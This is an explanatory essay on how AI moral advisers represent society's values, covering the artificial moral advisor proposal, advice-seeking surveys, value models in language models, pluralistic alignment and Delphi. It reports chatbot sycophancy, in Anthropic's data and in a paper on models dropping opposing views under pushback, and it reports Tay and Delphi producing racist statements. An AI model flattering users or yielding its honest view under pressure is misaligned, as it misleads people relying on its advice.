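# How AI moral advisers represent society's current values and keep that representation up to date

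## Moral advice from AI systems

A moral adviser is an AI system that people consult on ethical questions, such as whether to report a colleague's mistake or break a promise to a friend. Philosophers and computer scientists have designed some systems solely for this purpose, but many people ask a general-purpose chatbot. Both kinds of system depend on a value model, a representation of what people value. It may be a written list of principles or a pattern spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. People's values change, so a value model that fits a society well at first may fit it badly a few years later.

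### The artificial moral advisor

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed software that would tell a person which option best fits that person's own moral principles. They start from the premise that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment may still throw a cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the bin's contents go. A computer can supply these facts and save her the time of processing them.

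The user enters moral criteria, which for someone looking for a restaurant might include a concern for animal welfare. The software gathers information about nearby restaurants, checks it against the criteria and returns the best match, perhaps with a ranking of the others. Few people could state a moral theory on request, so Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the software present users with questions about particular situations, store the answers and derive rules from them. Users could also pick a ready-made version. A Catholic who wants to follow Church teaching but is unsure what it requires could choose an adviser whose criteria came from a Catholic expert.

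The philosophical model for AI moral advisers is Roderick Firth's "ideal observer." Firth argued that moral statements mean something about how such an observer would react, for example with approval. As Giubilini and Savulescu describe it, the observer knows every non-ethical fact and can hold them all in mind at once. It has no stake in the outcome, no passions and no inconsistencies, but is otherwise like a normal human being. Critics objected that no such person exists, and Giubilini and Savulescu reply, in effect, that a machine could come close.

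Firth's ideal observer gives "absolute" verdicts, which make no reference to anyone's particular outlook. Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor instead gives verdicts conditional on the user's principles, for example that someone with certain principles ought to go to a particular restaurant. Those principles also determine which facts are relevant, so the software does not need complete information. Giubilini and Savulescu reject relativism as a moral theory, but they accept a relativist adviser because it respects the user's autonomy.

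An adviser that follows its user's own values would serve a psychopath as efficiently as a saint. To prevent that, Giubilini and Savulescu add "moral filters", limits that a pool of experts would help to set, such as a ban on advising anyone to kill or steal. They defend the filters by pointing to principles that Western societies already enforce, including tolerance and the protection of life. Society's values therefore set minimum standards for the advice, and the user's own values determine the rest of it. Critics have objected that such advisers assume fixed values, and some later designers prefer a Socratic machine that questions the user and leaves the decision to her. The 2017 proposal does leave users some room to revise their values. A utilitarian whose adviser recommends giving away half her income might decide to give a third, or might conclude that she isn't a utilitarian.

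### Who asks chatbots for advice

Chatbot users normally describe their situation and ask what to do without specifying principles, so the system has to supply any weighing of values that the answer requires.

About half of US adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter do so daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Only 10% told Pew they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. On a broader question, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that 25% of US adults had at some time used AI for advice on a personal matter, while 50% had not and would not consider it.

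Neither question singles out moral advice, and other surveys cover only related uses. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) found that 27% of internet-using US adults use AI for emotional or social purposes. In the same survey, 26% of that group had explored their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs with a chatbot (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), which works out to about 7% of internet-using US adults.

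For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic automatically sorted about 639,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In roughly 6% of them, people sought personal guidance, asking what they themselves should do. Ethics was one of nine topics, but health, careers, relationships and personal finance made up 76% of these conversations. The ethics category probably understates how often moral questions come up, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. For example, if a user asked whether to hide a job offer from her employer, her question would be a moral one but would most likely be filed under careers.

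Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, asked 695 Americans directly about moral advice in two studies in 2025. People who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from chatbots more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. Taken alone, a general habit of asking for moral advice accounted for 81% of the association in the first study and 66% in the second. These correlations come from single surveys, so they can't establish causation. But they suggest that people who ask chatbots moral questions are not representative of the public, which is a problem for any company that hopes to learn the public's values from its users.

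### How far people trust the advice

When asked in the abstract, most Americans are wary of AI making ethical decisions. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make them, and 64% trusted it not much or not at all. Respondents also seemed to expect little improvement, since 10% thought AI was already better than professionals at complex ethical decisions and only 13% expected it to be better in a decade. But YouGov asked about *making* decisions, and a person who refuses to let AI decide may still want to know what it would recommend.

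Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested advice itself. They took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write competing replies in Appiah's style. Their main experiment split 642 people into three groups:

| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring AI |
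|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both replies, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both replies, without their sources | 53.7% |

The difference between the first and second rows is hard to interpret because some of it may come from the question. The first group said whom they would rather have advice from, whereas the other two said which reply was more useful. Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the AI label, which made people about seven percentage points less likely to choose the AI's reply. In four dilemmas the pattern reversed, and people liked the AI less once they had read its reply. In those cases, Appiah had given clear directions, while GPT-4's replies were abstract.

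In *A moral Turing test*, which Google DeepMind published, participants also agreed less with moral judgements they believed came from an AI, whether or not they were right about the source. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted human advisers more than AI ones but still tended to shift their own judgements towards the AI's advice. The title of Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, states a similar conclusion. Polls on trust are therefore a poor guide to influence, and an adviser with a faulty model of society's values could mislead even people who say they don't trust it.

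In Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (July 2026), Terwiesch relayed Appiah's explanation for GPT-4's performance against him: the system is persuasive, and its broad training let it find a "cultural average". If that is right, the chatbot already contains a value model, although nobody deliberately wrote one.

### How a chatbot acquires a value model

Meincke and colleagues note that most early attempts at artificial moral experts worked from rules. A modern chatbot instead uses a language model, a program that calculates how likely each possible next word in a text is, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers run the program on an enormous collection of writing, called the training data, and adjust the weights slightly after each error to improve its predictions.

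A language model picks up moral attitudes as a by-product of learning to predict text. It can better predict how a reply to a troubled letter-writer will continue if it has learned what such replies usually approve of and condemn. Its weights therefore come to reflect the attitudes that the people who wrote the training data held at the time, in proportion to how much they wrote. The data ends at some date, and the weights stay the same until the developers train the model again. A chatbot can look up recent web pages while composing an answer, but it still interprets them with the old weights.

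The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller and more carefully chosen material. In fine-tuning on human feedback, people read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, a choice called a preference comparison. Developers use many thousands of these comparisons to build a reward model, a second program that scores any answer by how much people would probably approve of it. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. If the people marking the answers dislike lectures about privacy, the chatbot will give fewer of them.

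A machine can take the place of the human graders. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with or flatter the user, in 9% of guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. To correct this, the company invented relationship problems and had Claude write two responses to each. A separate copy of Claude graded how well the responses followed its "constitution", a document that sets out how Claude should behave. The next version, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often on relationship questions. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between versions, so it can't credit the new training alone. Still, a company can clearly try to change the advice that all its users receive, and the resulting value model comes partly from the people who wrote the training data, partly from the graders and partly from the company's own view of good advice.

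However good the blend, a value model only describes what people value. A survey can check the claim that most people here think something is wrong, but it cannot settle the moral claim that the thing is wrong, since majorities have approved of practices that their grandchildren condemned. Firth's ideal observer belongs to a theory about moral claims, whereas Appiah's cultural average describes what people think. Giubilini and Savulescu keep the two kinds of claim apart by having the user supply the moral premise. With a chatbot they are easy to confuse, because a sentence like "that would be unfair to your colleagues" could be either.

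### An example: recording a meeting

In a fictitious case with invented figures, a manager asks a moral adviser whether an AI tool may record and summarise a team meeting without everyone being told. The law and the company's rules leave the matter open. When the adviser's makers gather their data, 40% of people in the society think such recording is wrong. The share rises to 55% after two years and 70% after four.

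The adviser needs some ordinary information, such as what the tool stores and who can read the summary. The manager may also supply a principle, such as treating her staff with respect. But to judge whether her staff would regard a silent recording as disrespectful, the adviser also needs some estimate of what they value.

The estimate has to include minority views too. Suppose that the team has eight members and resembles a random draw from the population. If 40% of people think the recording is wrong, about three members would agree, and the chance that none would is under 2% (0.6⁸). Telling everyone is already the considerate thing to do, even though most people see nothing wrong with staying silent. At 70%, five or six members would object, and the manager would be breaking a norm that most of her team holds. An adviser still using the original data would describe the recording as something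 most people accept, which stopped being true within two years.

The 70% could be mistaken about what is right, but the manager's decision would affect people who object to it, and almost any moral view gives that some weight. Even an adviser that took all its principles from the user would need to know about their objections. Giubilini and Savulescu allow for this on a small scale when they suggest sharing the software with a partner or close friends, so that it can take their values into account in choices that affect them. It would be impractical for a manager to ask every employee to enter a moral code, so her adviser has to estimate what they value from what it has learned about people like them.

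## What a society's current values are and how they enter moral advice

The manager's adviser had to estimate what her staff value because the recording would affect them. An adviser can also treat society's values as a circumstance of the choice, as evidence about what is right, or as an authority that a shared system ought to follow. An adviser that confuses these uses can describe public opinion accurately and still give bad advice.

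### Circumstance, evidence and authority

Values are a circumstance when the adviser treats them as facts about the people a choice affects. A host has a reason to leave pork off the menu if a guest doesn't eat it, even if the host sees nothing wrong with pork. Similarly, the manager has a reason to announce the recording if her staff would feel wronged if she didn't tell them. The national figure of 40% matters here only as a way to estimate what her eight staff members think. If she asks them and they all object, she can ignore the national figure.

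An adviser uses values as evidence when it treats people's judgements as a sign of what is right. Suppose the manager doesn't know whether silent recording is wrong in itself, and learns that the share of people who think so has risen from 40% to 70%. She should take the change seriously if it happened because people discovered that employers were using the summaries in performance reviews, even if her own staff would never find out about the recording. She would learn very little from a rise caused by a television drama that made recording look sinister.

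The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics of majority judgement in 1785. If each of 101 people has a 55% chance of judging a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. That falls to about 16% if each person's chance is 45%. A majority is therefore good evidence only if its members do better than chance and don't simply copy one another. Moral opinion often fails the second condition, because people in one society grow up with much the same schools, laws and newspapers.

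An adviser gives the public's values authority when it follows them because the public accepts them, whether or not the public is right. A company whose chatbot answers millions of managers has to choose a default on silent recording. Nobody elected its employees, and deferring to the public is one way to avoid imposing their opinions on everyone else. In the invented society, a company that followed the majority would have its chatbot approve of silent recording at first and disapprove two years later, even if nobody had found a new fact or argument.

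These uses can lead to different advice even when public opinion is the same. If 40% of people object to unannounced recording, some of the manager's team probably do too, and that is reason enough for her to announce it. But a chatbot that deferred to the majority would let her stay silent.

### Attitudes, norms and considered judgements

Researchers often don't say clearly what they mean by values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. It found that definitions of value alignment varied widely and were often shallow, and that some papers gave none. The phrase "society's values" is just as vague, and can refer to several things that a moral adviser needs to distinguish.

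A private attitude is a person's approval or disapproval of something, whether or not she says so. The 40% in the recording example is a share of private attitudes.

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes a social norm, roughly, as a rule that people prefer to follow provided they believe most others in their group follow it and think it ought to be followed. A group can therefore follow a norm that most of its members dislike. Most of the manager's team might dislike silent recording, for example, while each assumes that the others don't mind. Nobody complains, so the practice continues and everyone's mistaken assumption looks correct.

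An adviser that learned only from behaviour would make the same mistake. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. They point out that it might have learned to jostle people on a crowded New York street. Behaviour can also misrepresent a person's values. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, imagine an employee who values honesty but whose manager tells her to withhold information from a client during negotiations. Someone who watched only those negotiations would misjudge how much she values honesty.

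In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished "positive morality", the moral code a group actually shares, from "critical morality", the general principles people use to judge that code. Other writers call positive morality "conventional morality". An office's conventional morality might permit recording conversations without telling people. An employee who argues that this practice ignores her interest in controlling her own words is appealing to critical morality.

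Finally, there are considered judgements, a term from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He used the rest in reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their judgements and principles until they fit together. If an employee sincerely says she doesn't mind the recording before learning that the tool will keep her voice for five years and that the personnel department can search it, her answer isn't a considered judgement.

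Each use of society's values calls for different information:

| Use | What the adviser needs to know | About whom |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstance | Private attitudes and social norms | The people whom the choice affects |
| Evidence | Considered judgements and the reasons for them | People who are well informed and have little to gain |
| Authority | Which rules people accept for a shared system | Everyone who has to live with the system |

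An ordinary opinion poll on recording would not provide the information in the bottom row. A person may think silent recording is harmless and still want chatbots to recommend announcing it, because she doesn't trust every manager. In the invented society, 40% might think silent recording is wrong, while 80% would accept a rule that advisers should tell managers to announce any recording.

### Whose values, and at what date

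A claim to represent people's values can't be tested until someone specifies which people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which two groups of equal size answer a question with two options. In the first group 80% choose option A, and in the second 20% do, so the overall share is 50%. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second also gets 50% overall, even though it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

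If the groups were staff and managers, an adviser with this fault would tell a manager that few of her staff object to recording when most of them do. Reporting only the majority view would hide even more, because it leaves out the minority's size and who belongs to it. For a choice that affects particular people, the adviser needs the whole distribution of views and some idea of how it varies between groups.

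But it can't keep dividing the population into smaller groups indefinitely. When a random sample of 1,000 people is used to estimate the share who hold a view, the margin of error is about three percentage points. If only 50 of them are young women in office jobs, the margin for that group is about 14 points. Wu and Bodhwani warn that finer groups help only if the data can support them. A country's average is also a poor guide for a team spread over three countries, or for a profession such as nursing that has its own norms of confidentiality.

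How recent the information about people's values should be also depends on its use. Staff will react to next week's recording with the values they hold then, so an old survey can predict their reaction only if little has changed. As evidence of what is right, a recent judgement isn't better just because it is recent. Someone who thought hard about eavesdropping in 1960 may have reached a better judgement than someone who rushed through a poll this morning, although people today know more about what software can do with a recording. Authority has to come from people who live with the system now, because their predecessors' consent doesn't bind them.

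A value model can also be up to date on which abstract values people hold but out of date on how they apply them. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a polluting factory, which its defenders say helps the community by bringing jobs and its opponents say harms the community by damaging the environment. Both sides appeal to the same value. They add that a concrete interpretation of a value that works today may become outdated. People could care about privacy as much in year four as in year one but have changed their minds about whether it forbids silent recording.

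### Overton, distributional and steerable pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing a system to represent differing values instead of a single average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three versions of it, which Wu and Bodhwani use to classify later research.

A system has Overton pluralism if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Designers may then exclude some answers, for safety reasons, for example. A system with Overton pluralism would give the manager both the case for announcing the recording and the case for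 saying nothing.

Sorensen and colleagues see advice as a natural use for Overton pluralism, because seeing several competing judgements encourages people to deliberate. The danger is false balance, in which a fringe view is presented as if it had as much support as a widely held one. An adviser could avoid this by stating how much support each answer has, but it would need an accurate model of society's values.

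Distributional pluralism means that a system gives each answer as often as a named population would. If 40% of people object to silent recording, the system condemns it in 40% of its replies. This is useful for simulating a survey but would be absurd for giving advice, because two managers with the same question could get opposite answers by chance. A moral adviser needs to represent the distribution without sampling its advice from it. Sorensen and colleagues add that harmful opinions would appear as often as people hold them, and that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious target population.

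Under steerable pluralism, a system answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value. Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor is steerable in this sense because it answers from the user's principles, within limits set by moral filters. The manager could ask how a colleague who cares deeply about privacy would see the recording. But broad labels encourage stereotypes. Wu and Bodhwani note that a model may respond strongly to a group's name while exaggerating differences that the group's real members don't show.

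There is little research on Overton pluralism in specific populations. Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works available by October 2026 and found 29 that specified both a form of pluralism and a real population clearly enough to classify. None of the 29 examined whether a system covers the range of reasonable views within a particular country or subgroup. An adviser would need that coverage to explain to a manager how her own staff might disagree.

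*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that training on human approval makes chatbots agree with the user, so a system that represents a population well overall may drop the opposing view when someone pushes back. Its tests on two leading models under such pressure illustrate the problem. For example, if a manager insisted that nobody would mind, her AI adviser could stop mentioning the three people who probably would.

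### The argument for an accurate and current value model

The case for an accurate and current value model has three premises:

1. Good moral advice depends partly on what people in the society value.
2. A moral adviser usually can't ask those people, so it has to rely on a value model.
3. If the value model is inaccurate or out of date, some of the advice will be worse as a result.

If all three premises are true, a moral adviser needs an accurate model of society's current values. But premise 1 is ambiguous, because advice could depend on those values as a circumstance, as evidence or as an authority.

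Suppose most people in a society accept slavery, and a resident asks an AI adviser whether to shelter someone who has escaped. If the adviser treats public opinion as an authority, it will tell her to hand the person over. Premise 3 then fails along with premise 1, because a model of public opinion that understated support for slavery would produce better advice than an accurate one.

Treating public opinion as evidence does somewhat better. People in slave societies grew up with slavery, and many profited from it, so their approval was neither independent nor considered in Rawls's sense. An adviser that relied on considered judgements would discount much of that approval, but perhaps not enough, since a whole society can share a blind spot that affects even its calm and disinterested members. Later generations' condemnation of slavery is a standard example of moral progress, but the adviser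 can't survey people who haven't been born.

Public opinion matters to the resident as part of her circumstances, because she needs to know whether her neighbours will inform on her. But the owner would also feel wronged by the escape, and that shouldn't count in the owner's favour. An employee who objects to silent recording is complaining about the use of her own words, whereas the owner is complaining about losing control of another person. The adviser needs a moral principle to tell these complaints apart, and it can't get one by measuring how strongly people feel.

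The example also shows that premise 2 depends on who counts as "those people." Claims that a society accepted slavery usually leave out the people who were enslaved, who are also the people the resident's choice affects most. A value model that included them would show less acceptance, but if they were a minority, a simple majority would still go against them.

### From what people value to what is right

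David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to do. Kim and colleagues give the example of inferring that "dishonesty is ethical" from the fact that "few people are honest." An adviser would make the same mistake if it based a recommendation solely on its model of society's values.

*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considers "machines ought to have our values" as a further premise that could connect the two. Kim and colleagues reject a similar premise because people cheat and whole societies have condoned slavery and racism. They point to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began repeating their racist and misogynistic language. Designers can keep bad examples out of the training data, but then the machine's ethics come from the designers' principles rather than from observation.

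Kim and colleagues find the same problem in the Moral Machine, a website that had collected more than 30 million responses to dilemmas about driverless cars. Researchers used them to infer how strongly people in different regions prefer to save, for example, the young over the old. The scenarios left out race and ethnicity. Kim and colleagues call the result bad anthropology, because it omits prejudices that people have, and unsound ethics, because nobody has evaluated the remaining preferences.

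A narrower connecting premise is enough. The manager might accept that one shouldn't treat people in ways they would reasonably resent when this is easy to avoid. Since her staff would reasonably resent an unannounced recording, it follows that she should announce it. Kim and colleagues defend this general kind of reasoning. In their account, ethical principles set conditions that an action has to meet, and observing people's values, beliefs and behaviour can show whether it meets them. The is-ought gap is therefore no objection to using values as a circumstance, provided the adviser combines them with a sound principle.

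Using values as evidence assumes that some people's moral judgements tend to be right, and Kim and colleagues doubt that anyone could check this. They discuss a system that Anderson and Anderson trained on the intuitions of professional ethicists. They argue that to find out whether ethicists' intuitions are reliable, one would first have to know the correct principles, and could then rely on those instead. This objection may also count against relying on principles, since philosophers have to use judgement to choose them. Still, it shows that a poll can't measure wrongness directly.

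Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, finds a similar gap in each piece of data. A person who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep commitment or a whim, conforming, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence the system. Spizzirri argues that no further behavioural data can resolve this ambiguity. That seems too strong, because a follow-up question can reveal a misunderstanding and a second interview a month later can reveal a whim. But even if interviews confirmed that the person's commitment was sincere, stable and well informed, it could still be wrong.

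### The user's own values and deep disagreement

Someone who agrees with Giubilini and Savulescu that the adviser should work from the user's principles might reject premise 1 because only the user's values matter. This reply works fairly well against evidence and authority, since a user may think the public is wrong about recording and want advice based on her own view. It doesn't work against circumstance unless she cares nothing for other people. Even Giubilini and Savulescu would have the adviser remind a user that her partner is vegetarian when she books a restaurant for both of them.

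The reply is a stronger objection to premise 2. Users often know more about the people around them than any value model captures. A manager who has worked with the same eight people for years can probably guess who would mind, and the best advice may be to ask them. A value model is more useful when she deals with strangers, such as customers or job applicants, or when she is mistaken about her colleagues without realising it.

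The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so no ranking of them on one scale is correct. Spizzirri concludes that no single scoring function can represent human values completely. A system could keep a separate score for each value, but in Spizzirri's view this only postpones weighing them against each other until the system has to act. An adviser can postpone this longer than a driverless car can, because it can explain the conflict and leave the decision to the user. It still has to decide which considerations to mention and how much to say about each.

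Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine crowdsourcing of public judgements, fine-tuning on human feedback, and constitutional AI, which trains a system to follow written principles. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives a controversial output enough epistemic justification or political legitimacy.

When a society is divided, its current values could still be informative as a fact about the user's circumstances. In the recording example, after two years, 55% of people object and 45% don't. If both sides are equally well informed, so narrow a majority is little evidence of who is right, and it is a weak mandate for making every chatbot in the country condemn the practice. But the manager can estimate that four or five of her eight staff will object. Disagreement makes this estimate more useful to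 her, because she can't assume that other people think as she does.

A moral adviser therefore needs an accurate and current model of what the affected people value when a sound moral principle makes those values relevant and the user doesn't already know them. This limited need doesn't mean the adviser should recommend whatever most people approve of.

### Principles chosen by a fair process

If majority opinion isn't a good authority, a shared adviser's principles need another basis. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose that AI should follow principles that result from fair processes. They reject two common alternatives, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance to a system that works in many domains and affects several parties, and that neither adequately addresses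 the need to justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects, who have different beliefs about value.

The proposal develops an idea from Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which argues that the central task for theorists is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral differences, rather than to identify the "true" principles. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly favours principles that come from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse, and allows them to vary with local customs and contexts.

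The view's appeal is clearest from the position of someone in the minority. Suppose a user asks why a chatbot gives everyone advice that she considers wrong. If she and everyone else had a fair say in choosing the principles behind the advice, she has a reason to accept the arrangement without giving up her moral beliefs. People accept laws they voted against for much the same reason. If the chatbot's makers reply instead that the advice is correct, they assume what she disputes, and if they reply that most people prefer it, she learns only that she is outnumbered.

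Rawls's veil of ignorance is one candidate for such a process. People behind the veil choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will occupy in it, so they can't favour themselves. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes Gabriel's suggestion that people could choose principles for AI in this way. One advantage is that the public can understand and evaluate a principle more easily than a large dataset of individual choices. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses another of Rawls's ideas, public reason, to assess the fairness of written constitutions for AI and the consensus behind them. According to public reason, a constitution should be acceptable to everyone under its authority.

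Unlike majority opinion, a fair process passes the slavery test, because people who might turn out to be enslaved would have every reason to reject slavery, however popular it was. The view is also consistent with the is-ought gap, because it starts from an explicit moral premise about fairness. In the recording example, people who didn't know whether they would be the manager or one of her staff would probably want recordings announced. They could reach that conclusion whether 40% or 70% of the public objected, so the chatbot's default wouldn't have to reverse when opinion crossed 50%.

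In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) agrees that this is more plausible than assuming one correct value system, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. People do disagree about procedures, including whether children or foreigners should have a say and whether a bare majority is enough. Still, the new problem may be easier. Two people who will never agree about euthanasia may agree to settle the law on it by a vote.

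Another question is whether the process must actually take place. A philosopher can reason behind the veil of ignorance alone. Jürgen Habermas contrasted such solitary reasoning with argument addressed to the people affected, who can contest it, and he wanted the discussion to be real. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a "soft" version in which an AI system predicts the counterarguments affected people would make. It adds that simulations with language models still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. Even a perfect simulation would leave a difficulty for Gabriel and Keeling's view. If the user in the minority should accept the principles because she had a say in them, predicting what she would have said isn't enough.

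Agreement on principles also wouldn't guarantee that a system follows them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) distinguishes three sources of misalignment. A system's formal objective may not capture the intended goal, people may be unable to observe or verify what the system does, and the people involved may have conflicting values. Reducing one doesn't necessarily reduce the others. For example, a fair process for choosing principles addresses conflicting values, but a chatbot could still learn a distorted version of the chosen principle without the public noticing.

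For moral advice, fairness may be the wrong goal. The manager wants to know what she ought to do, and a fair process can choose a mistaken principle. Gabriel's decision to set aside "true" principles makes sense for a company that must choose one default for millions of people who disagree. It is less satisfying for a user who asks a moral question and wants to know whether there are good reasons to think the accepted answer is wrong.

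Fairly chosen principles don't remove the need for a value model either. Gabriel and Keeling argue that fair processes can generate a complete set of context-sensitive principles. Spizzirri doubts that written principles can settle hard cases, because a rule such as "be helpful and harmless" doesn't determine which goal takes priority when the two conflict. Principles may also refer directly to people's values. People behind the veil of ignorance might well choose the rule "respect others' reasonable expectations of privacy." To apply that rule to the meeting, the adviser would have to know what employees currently expect, which it can't learn from a rule everyone accepted years ago.

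## How a system learns what people value

An adviser's developers can estimate what employees expect from what people write, the moral judgements they give researchers, the chatbot answers they prefer, and what they do. Developers can also write principles into a system, but these record their own decisions and are not evidence of what the public values. Today's chatbots learn mainly from general text and preferred answers. The systems that learn from moral judgements and observed behaviour have mostly been experimental.

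### General training text

A language model picks up moral attitudes as it learns to predict text, but it could do so by copying moral phrases without organising the ideas behind them. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of 14 models to test whether this happens. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

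Researchers gave each model short descriptions of wrongdoing and recorded the numbers it computed internally. For example, they subtracted the average for other descriptions from the average for disloyal acts to get a "loyalty direction". They then fed in Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern and measured whether posts about loyalty lay further along that direction than other posts did. In all seven models that had received only general training, posts about each of the five concerns lay further along the matching direction than other posts, though sometimes only slightly. Pushing a model's internal numbers along a direction also shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire as expected in 68 of 70 tests, so these patterns affect what a model writes.

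A model can learn the difference between loyalty and fairness without learning how many people care about either. General text is a poor guide to how many people hold a value because some people write far more than others. A few hundred privacy campaigners may have published more about workplace recording than a million employees who quietly dislike it. Much of the text also predates newer tools, so a model may have been trained on a great deal of writing about phone tapping and very little about software that summarises meetings.

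### Delphi

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people to judge particular acts. The best-known system of this kind is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put online in October 2021. Visitors typed in an action and received a short verdict such as "it's rude". In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues traced the idea to a procedure Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a philosopher shows many people many moral cases and looks for patterns in their judgements. They intended Delphi to be descriptive, meaning that it predicts how people would judge an act, whether or not those judgements are right.

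Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples that each pair a situation with a judgement. Most came from an earlier dataset of rules of thumb about everyday life, written by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where users ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. The team also used software to generate variations, so the collection contains fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgements. For example, the software turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and marked the new sentence as one to reject. The crowdworkers were mainly white, educated Americans.

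The team started with a language model of 11 billion weights and trained it further on these examples. They then tested it on 1,000 new ones, with three crowdworkers rating each answer. By majority vote, the crowdworkers found 92.8% of Delphi's answers plausible. GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2020, scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when its prompt included examples. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. Delphi also responded sensibly to context. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

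Training on only 0.1% of the examples gave 86.9% accuracy on an automatic version of the test, and training on the full set gave 93.2%. The underlying model had probably already learned much of what it needed from general text.

The 92.8% figure measures agreement with crowdworkers like those who supplied the training data, not with Americans in general. Delphi's knowledge of other countries' norms was uneven. For example, it called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive. The test also accepted any plausible answer, so either verdict might pass on a question that divides people. And a verdict such as "it's rude" doesn't indicate whether 55% or 95% of people would agree.

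### Public failures and patches

The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and bad answers quickly spread on social media. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. Delphi also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, though it called spending $15 billion wasteful. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon visitors had to accept terms before asking a question.

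Jiang and colleagues later measured the bias. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people or people from places in conflict. When the statements said that people *should* have each right, Delphi rejected 0.2%. Some of the apparent prejudice may therefore have been a description of how the world treats poor people.

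To build an improved version, Delphi+, the team selected about 78,000 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and paid crowdworkers to correct the answers. Delphi+ rejected 0.7% of the original statements and 0.1% of the "should" versions. Another version added ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It breaks a situation into parts, judges each part using both Delphi and the rules, and looks for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. Its accuracy fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank, which contains crowdworkers' judgements, but rose by 3.7% on morally charged trick questions, so the rules probably made Delphi safer to consult.

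### The objection to machine verdicts

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues argue that Delphi was never purely descriptive. A survey reports what share of a group considers an act wrong, but Delphi answered "it's wrong", which tells the visitor how to regard the act, whatever Delphi's makers intended.

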